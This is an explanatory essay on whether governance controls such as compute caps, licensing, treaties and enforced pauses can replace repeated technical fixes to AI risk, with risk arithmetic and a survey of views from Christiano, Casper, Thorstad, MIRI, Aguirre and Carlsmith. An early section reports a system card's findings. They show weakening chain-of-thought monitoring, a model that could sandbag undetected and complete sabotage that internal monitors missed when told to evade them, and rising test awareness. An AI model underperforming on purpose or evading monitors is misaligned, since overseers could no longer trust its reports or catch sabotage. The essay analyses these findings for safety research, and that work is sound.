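# Governance controls as a lasting substitute for repeated technical fixes to AI risk

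## What would governance controls replace, and how long would they have to last?

People worried that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have two broad kinds of remedy. A technical fix makes an AI system itself safer or easier to oversee, for example through safety training or monitoring its reasoning. A governance control is a rule, backed by an institution, that limits who may build or use which AI systems.

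Governance controls and technical fixes usually work side by side. The idea that governance might replace a good part of the technical work comes from a suspicion that technical fixes don't last. Developers keep releasing more capable models, and a method that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's. If that keeps happening, safety depends on finding each new fix before the system that needs it arrives. An institution with inspectors, a budget and a willingness to punish violations might hold risk down for decades. In *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* (2022), Stephen Casper argued that permanently ending the danger from transformative AI is largely a governance problem, and Paul Christiano answered that narrower measures are in some sense just "delaying the inevitable".

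### Why a fix stops working

A technical fix rests on assumptions about the system it has to make safe. For example, many current models write out a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers found that they could read this passage, or have a second model read it, and catch a system working towards something it should not do. This monitoring works only if the model depends on the written reasoning for anything difficult and has little control over what that reasoning looks like. Both were observed properties of one generation of models, and nothing guaranteed that the next generation would share them. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way of monitoring AI agents, as Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

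A little over a year later both properties had weakened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the evidence. This safety document was published on 3 September with what was then the company's most capable broadly released model. In its standard tests, OpenAI gives Astra a task and then asks another model, the monitor, about Astra's conduct, such as whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding problem. The testers know the correct answer, so they can score the monitor's hits and false alarms. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the drop came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing, and the gap narrowed where it wrote at length. Showing the monitor everything, including Astra's actions, did not restore the earlier scores. The only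 monitors that improved were those that saw Astra's actions alone.

Astra also relies less on written reasoning. When testers switched it off, Astra could still do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could. OpenAI points to work by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Monitoring written reasoning can't detect misbehavior that a model carries out without it.

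The models' control over their reasoning grew even faster. OpenAI measured it with CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain keyword. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so models should be compared at similar lengths. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra filled its reasoning with thoughts about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. Obeying such instructions is harmless in itself, but OpenAI treats it as an early warning because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape it to mislead a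 monitor.

On present evidence, the problem is less serious than the percentages suggest. The most worrying results come from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring. Under those instructions, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks that the internal monitors missed, though a specialised monitor with access to the full record caught nearly all of them. The testers found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. Without such instructions, Astra seems to behave better than its predecessor, Sol. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitors raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning also showed awareness that it might be facing a test more often (9.6% of cases against 2.8%), which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. The improvement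 remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model voiced such awareness, but that check relies on the chain of thought, whose reliability is itself in doubt.

For the larger question, it matters most that chain-of-thought monitoring weakened because the model got better. As far as OpenAI can tell, nobody broke it. The company is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture did not cause the decline. The model's control over its reasoning rose during training, and the rise correlates with its ability to work without written reasoning at all. If later generations bring similar declines, OpenAI expects soon to have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current monitors. It is looking for replacements, including methods that read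 a model's internal activity directly. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, went further and put the chances "very high" that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will be unable to do its present job. That is one commentator's forecast, though it is not far from what OpenAI expects if the declines continue.

The reactions to OpenAI's Astra model included a governance proposal. Fortune, in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), described safety experts alarmed by the company's use of "looped" Transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly and so do more of their computation out of sight. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting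 group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industrywide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would use a rule to preserve a technical fix, the monitoring of models' reasoning. For now, OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond some limit without new ways of showing that its models are aligned. The system card does not specify the limit.

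### Could one good method carry over?

One failing monitor does not prove that every fix must fail. The company itself regards monitoring as a second line of defence behind alignment, meaning that the model does what the people responsible for it intend. Alignment methods might last even if monitoring methods do not. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "scaling" as one component of a safety goal, defined as how confident one wants to be that the same techniques would also work on more capable models.

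The hopeful argument works like an induction. If people can align one generation of systems well enough to trust it, they can use it to align the next, which is only somewhat more capable, and so on. In 2023 OpenAI built a team around this idea. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team had given itself four years to solve the whole problem, up to superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks). It planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then hand the remaining work to that AI. The idea outlasted the team, and Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He recalled that it had not been obvious beforehand that alignment would hold up under large-scale reinforcement learning (training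 by reward), and some early models trained this way cheated on tests or deceived their users at worrying rates.

There is some direct evidence that fixes carry over to larger models. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents looked for training methods to fix ten common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery of the user. Their best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, explains why a 4.5-fold step in size might not resemble the step to a system that outthinks its overseers. As long as a person can read a transcript and tell whether the model misbehaved, the developer can correct the method by trial and error. When the system is smarter than its overseers, they can no longer reliably tell. The induction from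 each model to the next requires someone to check every step, and checking is hardest for the steps that matter most.

The disagreement is over whether the chance of failure shrinks, stays level, or grows from one generation to the next. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, Noam Brown asked for alignment techniques that improve with scale as AI agents do, which implies that a fixed technique would fall behind. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. Leike does not promise a final fix either. "We have to actually keep doing the work to get it done," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

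### The four controls, and what it takes to keep them

Anyone who doubts that the run of fixes will hold can look to four main governance controls.

- **A compute cap** is a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The attraction is that the regulator has to count operations and need not judge whether a system is safe.
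- **Licensing** forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model of a certain kind, unless an authority has approved it in advance. Here somebody does have to judge, and the developer waits for the answer.
- **An international regime** is a treaty or agreement between states together with the bodies that run and verify it. It can carry a cap, a licensing rule or a pause across borders.
- **An enforced pause** is a halt to some kind of AI development with penalties behind it. The penalties distinguish it from the voluntary kind. After deciding that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards until it did; the company had written the requirement and judged compliance itself.

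These controls overlap in practice. A licensing rule may apply only above a certain number of FLOP, and a cap set at the level of today's largest systems amounts to a pause on anything bigger.

The case for relying on such controls is that institutions need mostly upkeep rather than invention, and that societies have long practice at upkeep. Invention means finding a new solution because the old one has stopped working. OpenAI's search for a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring is an example, since capable people may spend a great deal of money on it and find nothing. Upkeep means repeating known tasks, such as inspecting, funding and punishing, so that an existing solution keeps working. An inspector who visits the same data centre every spring already knows how to inspect it. Upkeep can fail too, but for other reasons, such as a lapsed budget, an inspector who ignores violations, or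 a government that decides the rule no longer suits it.

Governance controls and technical fixes both need upkeep. A compute cap becomes outdated as better methods (algorithmic progress) let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, and someone then has to work out a new number. For technical fixes, the upkeep includes routine work such as OpenAI's retesting of each model against the tricks that got past earlier safeguards. The two remedies differ in how much upkeep they need, and the size of that difference is an empirical question. A legislature usually repeals a control in public, which gives people warning, but if officials gradually stop applying a control that remains law, it can be gone for years before anyone notices.

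### How low, and for how long?

The arithmetic below illustrates roughly how much a control would have to achieve to count as durable. None of the inputs is an estimate of real AI risk.

Annual risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. If it stays constant at *r*, the chance of a century passing without a catastrophe is (1 − *r*)^100.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance of a century without catastrophe |
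|---|---|
| Constant annual risk of 1% | 37% |
| Constant annual risk of 0.1% | 90% |
| Constant annual risk of 0.01% | 99% |
| One new technical fix a year, each with a 0.5% chance of catastrophic failure | 61% |
| A regime that lasts 50 years on average and takes 10 to rebuild (annual risk 0.01% while it stands, 1% while it is down) | 84% |

Even a 1% annual risk of catastrophe makes one more likely than not over a century. The row for technical fixes shows the same effect. If each fix works 199 times out of 200, which is very good engineering, a hundred fixes in a row still leave a 39% chance that at least one fails catastrophically. For a 90% chance of a century without catastrophe, each fix could fail only about once in a thousand times.

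That row assumes that the yearly chance of failure stays constant, but optimists about alignment expect it to fall. If they are right, and each year's fix is a tenth less likely to fail than the one before (0.5%, then 0.45%, then 0.405%), the yearly risks add up to only about 5%. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe then settles near 95%, however long the series runs. Repeated fixes therefore add up to a large risk only if the yearly risk does not fall. If each generation of systems is harder to make safe than the last, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is lower than the row's 61%.

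In an average cycle of 60 years, the regime in the last row works for 50 years and is down for 10. The average annual risk is therefore (50 × 0.01% + 10 × 1%) ÷ 60, or about 0.175%, which gives an 84% chance of getting through a century safely. About 95% of the risk comes from the years when the regime is down. Eliminating all risk while the regime is working would raise the 84% to only 85%. Halving the time it takes to rebuild would raise it to 90%, and so would doubling the regime's average life. On these numbers, a reformer with limited energy should worry less about loopholes in a working regime than about how fast the world could rebuild a failed one.

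This result depends heavily on the assumed 1% annual risk in the gaps. Chips and know-how may pile up while a regime holds developers back, so its collapse could release several years of progress at once. If the annual risk in the gaps is 3% instead, the chance of a safe century drops to about 60%, and the regime does no better than the yearly technical fixes.

A century may be the wrong test. If a control only has to hold until researchers find an alignment method that does carry over, 20 years might be enough. A regime with a 2% annual chance of collapse lasts 50 years on average, but it still has a 33% chance of collapsing within the first 20. A 90% chance of lasting 20 years would require an annual chance of collapse near 0.5%, which means an average life of about two centuries.

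The regime could collapse without a catastrophe following, though. If nobody rebuilds it and the annual risk is then 1% for the rest of the 20 years, the total chance of catastrophe over the period is a little under 4%, compared with 18% with no regime at all. That total includes the two-in-three chance that the regime survives. If it does collapse, the chance is still only about 10%, because the regime will have been in place for some of the years. A fragile control can therefore be well worth having as a temporary measure, setting aside the downsides of the delay itself, but it is a poor permanent solution.

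### Risk that stays low for good

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the most ambitious version of lasting safety in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The book deals with existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny without recovery. Ord defines existential security as a place where such risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the key passages and shows how demanding it is for risk to stay low. Ord considers a risk of 1% per century, equivalent to the 0.01% a year in the best row of the table. He calls this only an excellent start, because at that rate humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has survived so far.

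Ord's solution is for risk to keep falling. If each century's risk is a tenth lower than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of surviving every century is about 90.5%. He describes a risk budget for the whole future, of which each generation may use only a little. A constant risk would also work if it were tiny. The post calculates that one chance in 100 trillion per year, kept up for a trillion years, adds up to about 1%. Either way, something has to keep the risk down long after the people who first lowered it are gone. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, since some efforts reduce risk in many periods at once. He includes institutions for managing existential risk among them, and makes the strongest form of the upkeep claim, that such efforts could make risk fall "even with a constant amount of effort over time".

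David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that anyone has justified the assumption that existential risk will fall and stay low. *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenges the view that reducing this risk has astronomical value. It begins with a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Reducing only this century's risk by some fraction adds at most one century's worth of value, because the risk returns to *r* in the next century. A larger value requires assuming that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which risk drops and stays low.

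The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how far risk falls later. Thorstad considers a dangerous period of two centuries, each with 20% risk, and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If risk afterwards settles at 1% per century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 16, and at 0.01% it is worth 160. Nearly all the value comes from the assumption about later risk, which needs its own argument. The usual reason for thinking that risk is high now, that technologies have unprecedented destructive power, does not show that risk will fall. Future technologies will presumably be more powerful still, which if anything suggests that risk will rise.

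Thorstad considers several candidates for the missing argument and finds each too weak. Greater international unity would give decision-makers a larger constituency to protect, but a country with 5% of the world's population could expand its constituency twentyfold at most, and he thinks a lasting fall in risk needs far more than that. Political reforms can make governments more patient, though voters may reject a government much more patient than they are. He thinks better of an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer and so drive risk towards zero. But its proofs assume that spending goes where it does the most good, while in reality each country would rather leave the protection of everyone to the others. The proofs also rely on safety research continuing to produce results, so even the best available argument for a lasting fall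 in risk depends on further invention.

He is open to the idea that international institutions founded now might last several centuries, but he finds it hard to believe that they or their successors would last millions of years. In a footnote, he also sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage such risks, so the paper offers no argument against that view.

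Most proposed AI controls would need to last for far less than millions of years, and Thorstad's doubts about the distant future are a much weaker objection to a plan for twenty or even a hundred. Such a plan still needs a separate argument that its controls would keep working. Showing that a compute cap or a treaty would lower risk in the year it takes effect doesn't establish that it would still do so in year thirty, when the original alarm has faded and the people who drafted the rule have retired. The likeliest source of evidence for that is the record of institutions that have already had to last that long.

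## Who thinks institutions can do the work of technical fixes, and who disagrees?

Most people who worry about catastrophe from AI want both better institutions and better technical methods, but they disagree about how much technical work would remain if the institutions worked. Some expect very little. Others want institutions mainly to give researchers time, and a third group thinks that institutions and technical work can only succeed together.

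### Delaying the inevitable

One of the earliest cases for institutions came from an alignment researcher. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) argued in four steps that solving alignment, which he called "AI control", would still leave the world with a harder political problem.

1. Future technologies will make irreversible destruction easier and easier, and AI is only one of them.
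2. Sooner or later, humanity will survive only if it can coordinate well enough to stop anyone from using such a technology.
3. A world that coordinated that well could also stop anyone from building unsafe AI.
4. So a world that coordinates in time does not need to have solved alignment, and a world that never coordinates will not be saved by it.

Christiano accepted that alignment only delays the need for coordination, but he thought the delay valuable enough to justify the work. In an online exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, he modeled this with two probabilities. *P*₁ is the probability that the world coordinates before anyone can build AI that would be catastrophic without alignment, and *P*₂ is the probability that it coordinates before the next destructive technology after that. Solving alignment would raise the chance of a good outcome from *P*₁ to 1 if AI were the last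 danger, but only to *P*₂ if other dangers follow, because the world would still have to coordinate before the next one arrives. Christiano claimed that *P*₂ − *P*₁ is at least half of 1 − *P*₁, which means that a world that had failed to coordinate before AI would still have at least an even chance of coordinating before the next destructive technology.

Suppose, for illustration, that *P*₁ is 20%. If the chance of coordinating later is 50%, *P*₂ is 60%, so solving alignment triples the chance of a good outcome. If the chance of coordinating later is only 10%, *P*₂ is 28%, and solving alignment adds 8 percentage points instead of 40.

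Dai thought the even chance was far too high. He did not see how it followed from the essay's argument that AI could help coordination about as much as it helps destruction. Aligned and unaligned AI systems would usually both want to prevent a technology that destroys everything, but he worried that they might have less reason to cooperate in guarding against philosophical mistakes. An AI that defers to people may need a long time to work out how to improve itself, or merge with another AI, without losing what those people care about. An AI without that concern would gain by moving ahead, so it would not agree to wait. Christiano answered that such hurdles could at most halve the value of alignment work, but his answer relies on the even chance that Dai disputed.

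*ASI existential risk*, a talk by the physicist Michael Nielsen, disputes the idea that alignment work delays the danger at all. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make other dangerous technologies to develop, whether or not the AI itself goes rogue. He argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards those capabilities and does nothing to make the world less vulnerable to them. In Christiano's model, that would mean less time to coordinate before the next technology arrives, and so a lower *P*₂.

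Whoever is right about the size of the delay, the model treats technical work as a way to give institutions more time, while many later writers want the reverse. If the four steps hold, no series of technical fixes would ever be enough, however good each one was.

### Guarding the factories

Christiano summarised the essay in a round-up, *Recent AI control posts*. One reader of the round-up doubted that anyone could coordinate so thoroughly without AI doing intrusive surveillance everywhere. Christiano replied with a thought experiment he called a singleton-lite. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The lite version needs something like a modern state's monopoly on violence, plus exclusive access to technology invented after a certain date.

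Christiano set his illustration in 1950. An agency controls all the powerful computers, so nobody outside it can run an AI. It also controls all chip manufacturing, so nobody else can build such computers. Nobody can set up a rival chip factory either, because the agency controls the advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis that a factory depends on. Its main job is then to defend factories and data centres and to stop criminals from building a parallel industry. That would take hundreds of people working together, and states already watch for criminal groups of that size. Christiano thought this much better than letting everyone own powerful computers and watching closely enough to stop any harmful use.

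Christiano's date stood in for some future one, so a singleton-lite might control, for example, only what people invent after 2040. He did not propose taking today's technology away from anyone. Several readers were still appalled, and one preferred destruction by AI to such an agency. Another asked how people could remove it from power, and what would counterbalance it once it alone had advanced technology. Christiano protested that he had said people could imagine such a body, not that they should create it. He added that a democracy can pass and enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship.

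It is still unclear whether a singleton-lite could be removed. Voters can dismiss a democratic government partly because courts, armies, companies and other countries also hold power, and a singleton-lite would concentrate much of that power. The participants also argued over nuclear weapons, which states already keep out of private hands without restricting everyday liberty much. A critic pointed out that those restrictions did not stop North Korea. The world has kept the bomb from most of those who might have wanted it, but that would not be enough for a technology that a single reckless group could use to end civilisation.

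The design also assumes that dangerous technology needs a large industry. If better methods let a small group build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, controlling the chip factories would no longer be enough. Christiano himself doubted that anyone could run a stable singleton-lite without significant progress on alignment, so even this extreme form of governance might not replace technical work entirely.

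### Five conditions, and a problem like nuclear weapons

Casper, then at MIT, asked in 2022 what it would take for the danger from transformative AI to end. He listed five properties that whoever controls the technology, the "TAI regime", would need. The regime must be exclusive, so that people who would cause havoc cannot join, and benevolent, so that it aims at a good future rather than at profit or power. It must be stable enough to avoid being overthrown or decaying from within. Its AI systems must be aligned. It should also be resilient enough to survive disasters, though Casper called this only "really nice to have".

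Casper expected trouble with all five properties. He argued that a leading developer may find it hard to keep rivals out, because five organisations had produced similar image generators between April and November 2022. On stability, he cited the Republic of Venice, by his account the longest continuous government in history, which changed considerably over its 1,100 years. Alignment research secures only one of the properties. For exclusivity and benevolence, Casper looked to measures that make unsafe AI harder to build, such as regulators, audits and influence over the supply of hardware, and for stability and resilience, to the ability to respond when something goes wrong. He thought these measures might matter at least as much as alignment.

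The conditions can also conflict. Exclusivity and stability make a bad regime as hard to remove as a good one, so a mistake about whether a regime is benevolent could become permanent. Readers had raised the same problem with the singleton-lite.

In his reply, Christiano doubted that access to transformative AI would be the main lever for preventing destructive acts. He expected that solving alignment would give the world an unknown amount of time before the next danger, and that politics might change more the longer that time lasted. Casper answered that many useful governance measures are specific to AI, and he left open whether the larger problem concerned AI or government in general.

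A different commenter argued that alignment would do more for institutions than Casper allowed. Laws and contracts restrain people because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else, and anyone who was could mostly ignore them. Learning to align systems across huge gaps in ability would therefore solve a more general problem than making states serve their citizens. Casper granted that safer methods could make well-meaning developers more competitive, but said that an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist's goals would still be a disaster. Both points can be true, because inspections and penalties may restrain the companies and states that build AI but do little to control AI systems that are far more capable than the inspectors. An institution that relies on these tools has to act before anyone builds such a system.

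By March 2025 Casper was arguing more broadly that AI safety is a never-ending institutional struggle. He reasoned that either one coalition will monopolise transformative AI or the technology will spread. He considered monopoly unlikely, since nuclear weapons might have let one country dominate the world in the 1940s and none did. If AI spreads, he argued, some of the people who control it will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. Alignment is then enough for safety only if operators are reliably responsible and no catastrophe arises from complex effects across society. He thought both conditions were highly uncertain.

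Nuclear technology is his main example. He wrote that the technical problem is virtually solved, because reactors produce power and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to. The world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. He therefore thinks people who care about AI safety should prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparation.

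According to the earlier post, the danger can end only if the technology stays exclusive, but the later one predicts that it will spread. Together, they suggest that the danger is unlikely to end and would have to be managed permanently. That fits the definition of upkeep well, except that the managers would keep encountering new kinds of AI.

The nuclear comparison also depends on an earlier engineering success. Institutions can focus on the people who hold bombs because a bomb has no aims and does what its designers expect. When challenged on this, Casper said that researchers were more likely than not already good enough at alignment. Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's replay somewhat supports this, but the doubts about test awareness and monitoring make that evidence weaker than the evidence that a reactor works.

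### Good practice and compliance

Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, replied to Casper under the 2025 post. He agreed that AI governance was not on track but rejected the suggestion that alignment was easy. He argued that to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both find adequate safety practices and make sure that the relevant people follow them. He thought each of these very hard, and doubted the first because "forever is a very long time".

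On this account, someone who gives up on a permanent ban needs both technical and institutional success. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 50% chance of finding adequate practices and institutions have an independent 20% chance of securing compliance. The chance of both is 10%. Doubling the institutions' chance would double the total, but even perfect compliance would raise it only to 50%, because half the time there would be no adequate practices to enforce.

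Byrnes compared the situation to laboratory safety. Some researchers study potential pandemic viruses without the strictest containment (BSL-4), but nobody concludes from this that inventing BSL-4 was a waste of time. In his view, some people should make it cheaper and easier to use, others should press laboratories to adopt it, and others can argue that certain experiments should not happen at all. Casper replied that he did not object to alignment solutions existing, but that frontier companies and their allies gave them more attention than their usefulness justified. He also objected that progress on alignment could speed up AI development and increase the risk of misuse.

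Another commenter disputed the word "never-ending", arguing that better coordination is largely a matter of being smarter and that humanity is close to creating or becoming something much smarter. The critical period would then last "a few decades at most", after which present institutional problems would be obsolete. Casper suspected that this view assumed ordinary institutions would lose control to a small regime. The commenter denied this and said institutions would change, as they had with democracy and the internet.

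If the commenter is right, governance controls would be far easier to sustain, because they would have to last for decades rather than centuries. But whatever takes over from them has to use its intelligence for purposes that people share, and the commenter acknowledged that much of this handover would be technical. So institutions could give up the controls only if somebody solved alignment, or at least found a way to make people smarter.

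How strict the controls must be in the meantime also depends on the quality of the technical work. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano defined a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. If safe AI is nearly as efficient as unsafe AI, people have little reason to choose the unsafe kind. Informal cooperation among researchers might then be enough, perhaps with mild regulation, since researchers tend to prefer projects they think benefit humanity.

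Christiano estimated that if unsafe systems were ten times as productive as safe ones, the advantage would compound, and the share of the world's influence held by those who invested in unsafe systems could grow between 30-fold and 1,000-fold in a decade. Even a little cheating would soon matter a great deal, so an institution would have to stop almost all of it. He thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap but little chance of handling a tenfold one. He therefore saw more value in raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of the efficiency of unsafe ones than in raising them from 1% to 10%. These are rough judgements from a simple model, but they explain why a small improvement in either institutions or technical fixes can partly make up for a small shortfall in the other, while the combination can still fail if either is very weak.

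### A halt, tools or stages

Institutions can address dangerous AI most directly by stopping people from building it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls this capability restraint. His 2026 essay on the subject compares several proposals that use restraint for quite different purposes.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to halt AI development. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome if they don't. The institute's paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how countries could first build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. They might then use it for a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. MIRI has also drafted an international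 agreement for such a halt. The institute itself has moved from technical alignment to governance, as Byrnes mentioned in his exchange with Casper.

A halt comes close to replacing technical fixes while it lasts, because no new systems arrive to make existing fixes obsolete. But MIRI expects the halt to end. Its leading thinkers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doubt that people at their present intelligence can solve alignment, so they want to use the time to make humans smarter and let the enhanced humans solve it. Carlsmith expects the biological route to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancement and create people who have it, and those people would then have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. Copying human minds into computers could speed up the research, but he thinks trustworthy copies are still quite far away.

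Carlsmith doubts that countries can sustain a halt for several decades, since many actors could develop AI unsafely and a change of political leadership could take a country out of the agreement. He also objects to abandoning alignment research during the halt. If it ends early, a world that spent those years only on preserving it will be little better prepared than it was at the start.

The ban can also directly help the technical work. A LessWrong commenter on *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* argued that without a global ban, any superintelligence project will want to deploy too early because others are free to build one too. The ban is meant to give researchers time to narrow the gap between what they understand and what they would need to. If that is right, no technical method can be safe enough in a race, since nobody will have time to finish it.

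The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants to stop developers from building AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability, while still allowing "tool AI" that remains under human direction. He compares this to the limits governments have already placed on nuclear weapons and the bioengineering of humans. Enforcement would rely partly on hardware. Carlsmith reports that the mechanisms include chips that reveal their location or connect only to approved machines, meters and speed limits for running models, and verifiable records of training.

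Aguirre's proposal is the clearest case of substitution, because banning superintelligent agents removes the need to align them. AI tools would still need ordinary technical work to make them reliable and hard to misuse. Regulators would also have to decide when a tool has become too general or too autonomous, which is harder than counting chips, and they might have to decide again whenever the tools improve. Aguirre hopes that tools can deliver many of the benefits people want from more powerful systems. Carlsmith expects them to fall further short, which would create pressure to relax the limits for as long as they were in place. He regards both tool AI and a global pause as useful temporary stages, because lasting restraint needs lasting enforcement and could mean permanently losing the main benefits of superintelligence.

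Under Carlsmith's own proposal, developers would have to meet a further safety standard before moving to each new level of capability. He takes this structure from responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to match their safeguards to the capability of each new system. The regime doesn't depend on anyone having solved the problem permanently. Its standards could also change if unapproved projects started to catch up, since waiting for near-certainty while a less careful developer takes the lead might increase the danger.

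Within one country, such a regime would be a form of licensing. A company would submit a detailed safety argument to a neutral agency. Competitors would not need to see the company's secrets, and the agency would not need to build AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Approval is much harder between rival countries. An American developer might have to show its most valuable methods to an international body with Chinese staff, and American officials would expect those methods to leak. The leading country could share everything and lose its lead, or the agreement could forbid progress. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted verification or a more neutral reviewer could offer a middle option, but he does not claim to have one. A plain halt avoids the problem because nobody has to approve the next step, but for the same reason it provides no agreed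 way to end the halt.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers international bans and pauses "largely futile" because, it argues, no major power will give up developing AI while its adversaries may be advancing theirs, openly or in secret. It still sees a use for treaties and sanctions against some threats. Carlsmith takes the difficulty seriously but thinks political will could change sharply as AI does, and that rivals who believed in the danger might each prefer restraint as long as the other held back. R Street's objection is therefore strongest against plans that need every major power to agree now. National rules are more achievable, although foreign competition limits how much they can do.

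Staged restraint doesn't end the stream of technical fixes, because each level needs a new safety argument, which may require a new invention. But when a fix is missing, everyone waits under an effective staged regime, whereas in an open race a developer releases the system without it. In the earlier illustration, one new fix a year, each with a 0.5% chance of failure, gave a 61% chance of a safe century. If a regime slowed the pace to one generation every four years, there would be 25 fixes instead of 100, and the chance would be 88%. If the extra time also cut the failure rate to 0.1% per fix, the chance would be about 98%. These figures assume that all the risk comes from approved new systems and that the regime itself never fails.

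### What each position asks of an institution

Few of these proposals claim full substitution, and those that come closest need institutions to last longest.

| Position | What it claims for institutions | How long they must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton-lite | Full substitution, as a thought experiment that may itself need aligned AI | Indefinitely |
| Aguirre | Full substitution for aligning superintelligent agents, but not for making tools safe | As long as someone could build such agents |
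| Casper in 2025 | Substitution for much further alignment work, on the view that present methods are probably good enough | Indefinitely |
| MIRI | Bought time | Until the field can justify resuming |
| Byrnes | Complementarity, unless humanity never builds superintelligence | As long as people must follow the safety practices |
| Carlsmith | Complementarity, with bought time at each stage | Even a few years would help |

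Christiano's 2016 argument doesn't fit neatly into the table, because he thought coordination would eventually be decisive but still wanted alignment research to give people more time to coordinate.

The required durations differ greatly. If nobody rebuilds it after a collapse, the illustrative regime with a 2% annual chance of collapse has a 94% chance of lasting three years and an 82% chance of lasting ten, but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. An institution that would serve Carlsmith's purpose quite well could therefore be far too short-lived for Aguirre's. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, an institution would need an annual chance of collapse of about 0.1%. It would also have to stay effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

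## How quickly do compute limits lose their effect?

An AI model has three technical ingredients: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds, but compute comes from physical chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes compute unusually well suited to regulation. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a government can deny someone access to chips more easily than to ideas. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and operations. A few companies also dominate its supply chain.

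These properties let a regulator find out how much computing power somebody has, but not what that person can do with it. As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP trains a better model each year. Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of compute governance, along with better hardware and specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They advise governments to revisit the controls periodically. Whether a compute limit needs routine upkeep or something much harder depends on how often governments would have to revisit it.

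### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has put numbers on the halt it wants. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. People could go on using existing AI models, but the agreement would stop anyone from training much better ones. Its main technical rules are these:

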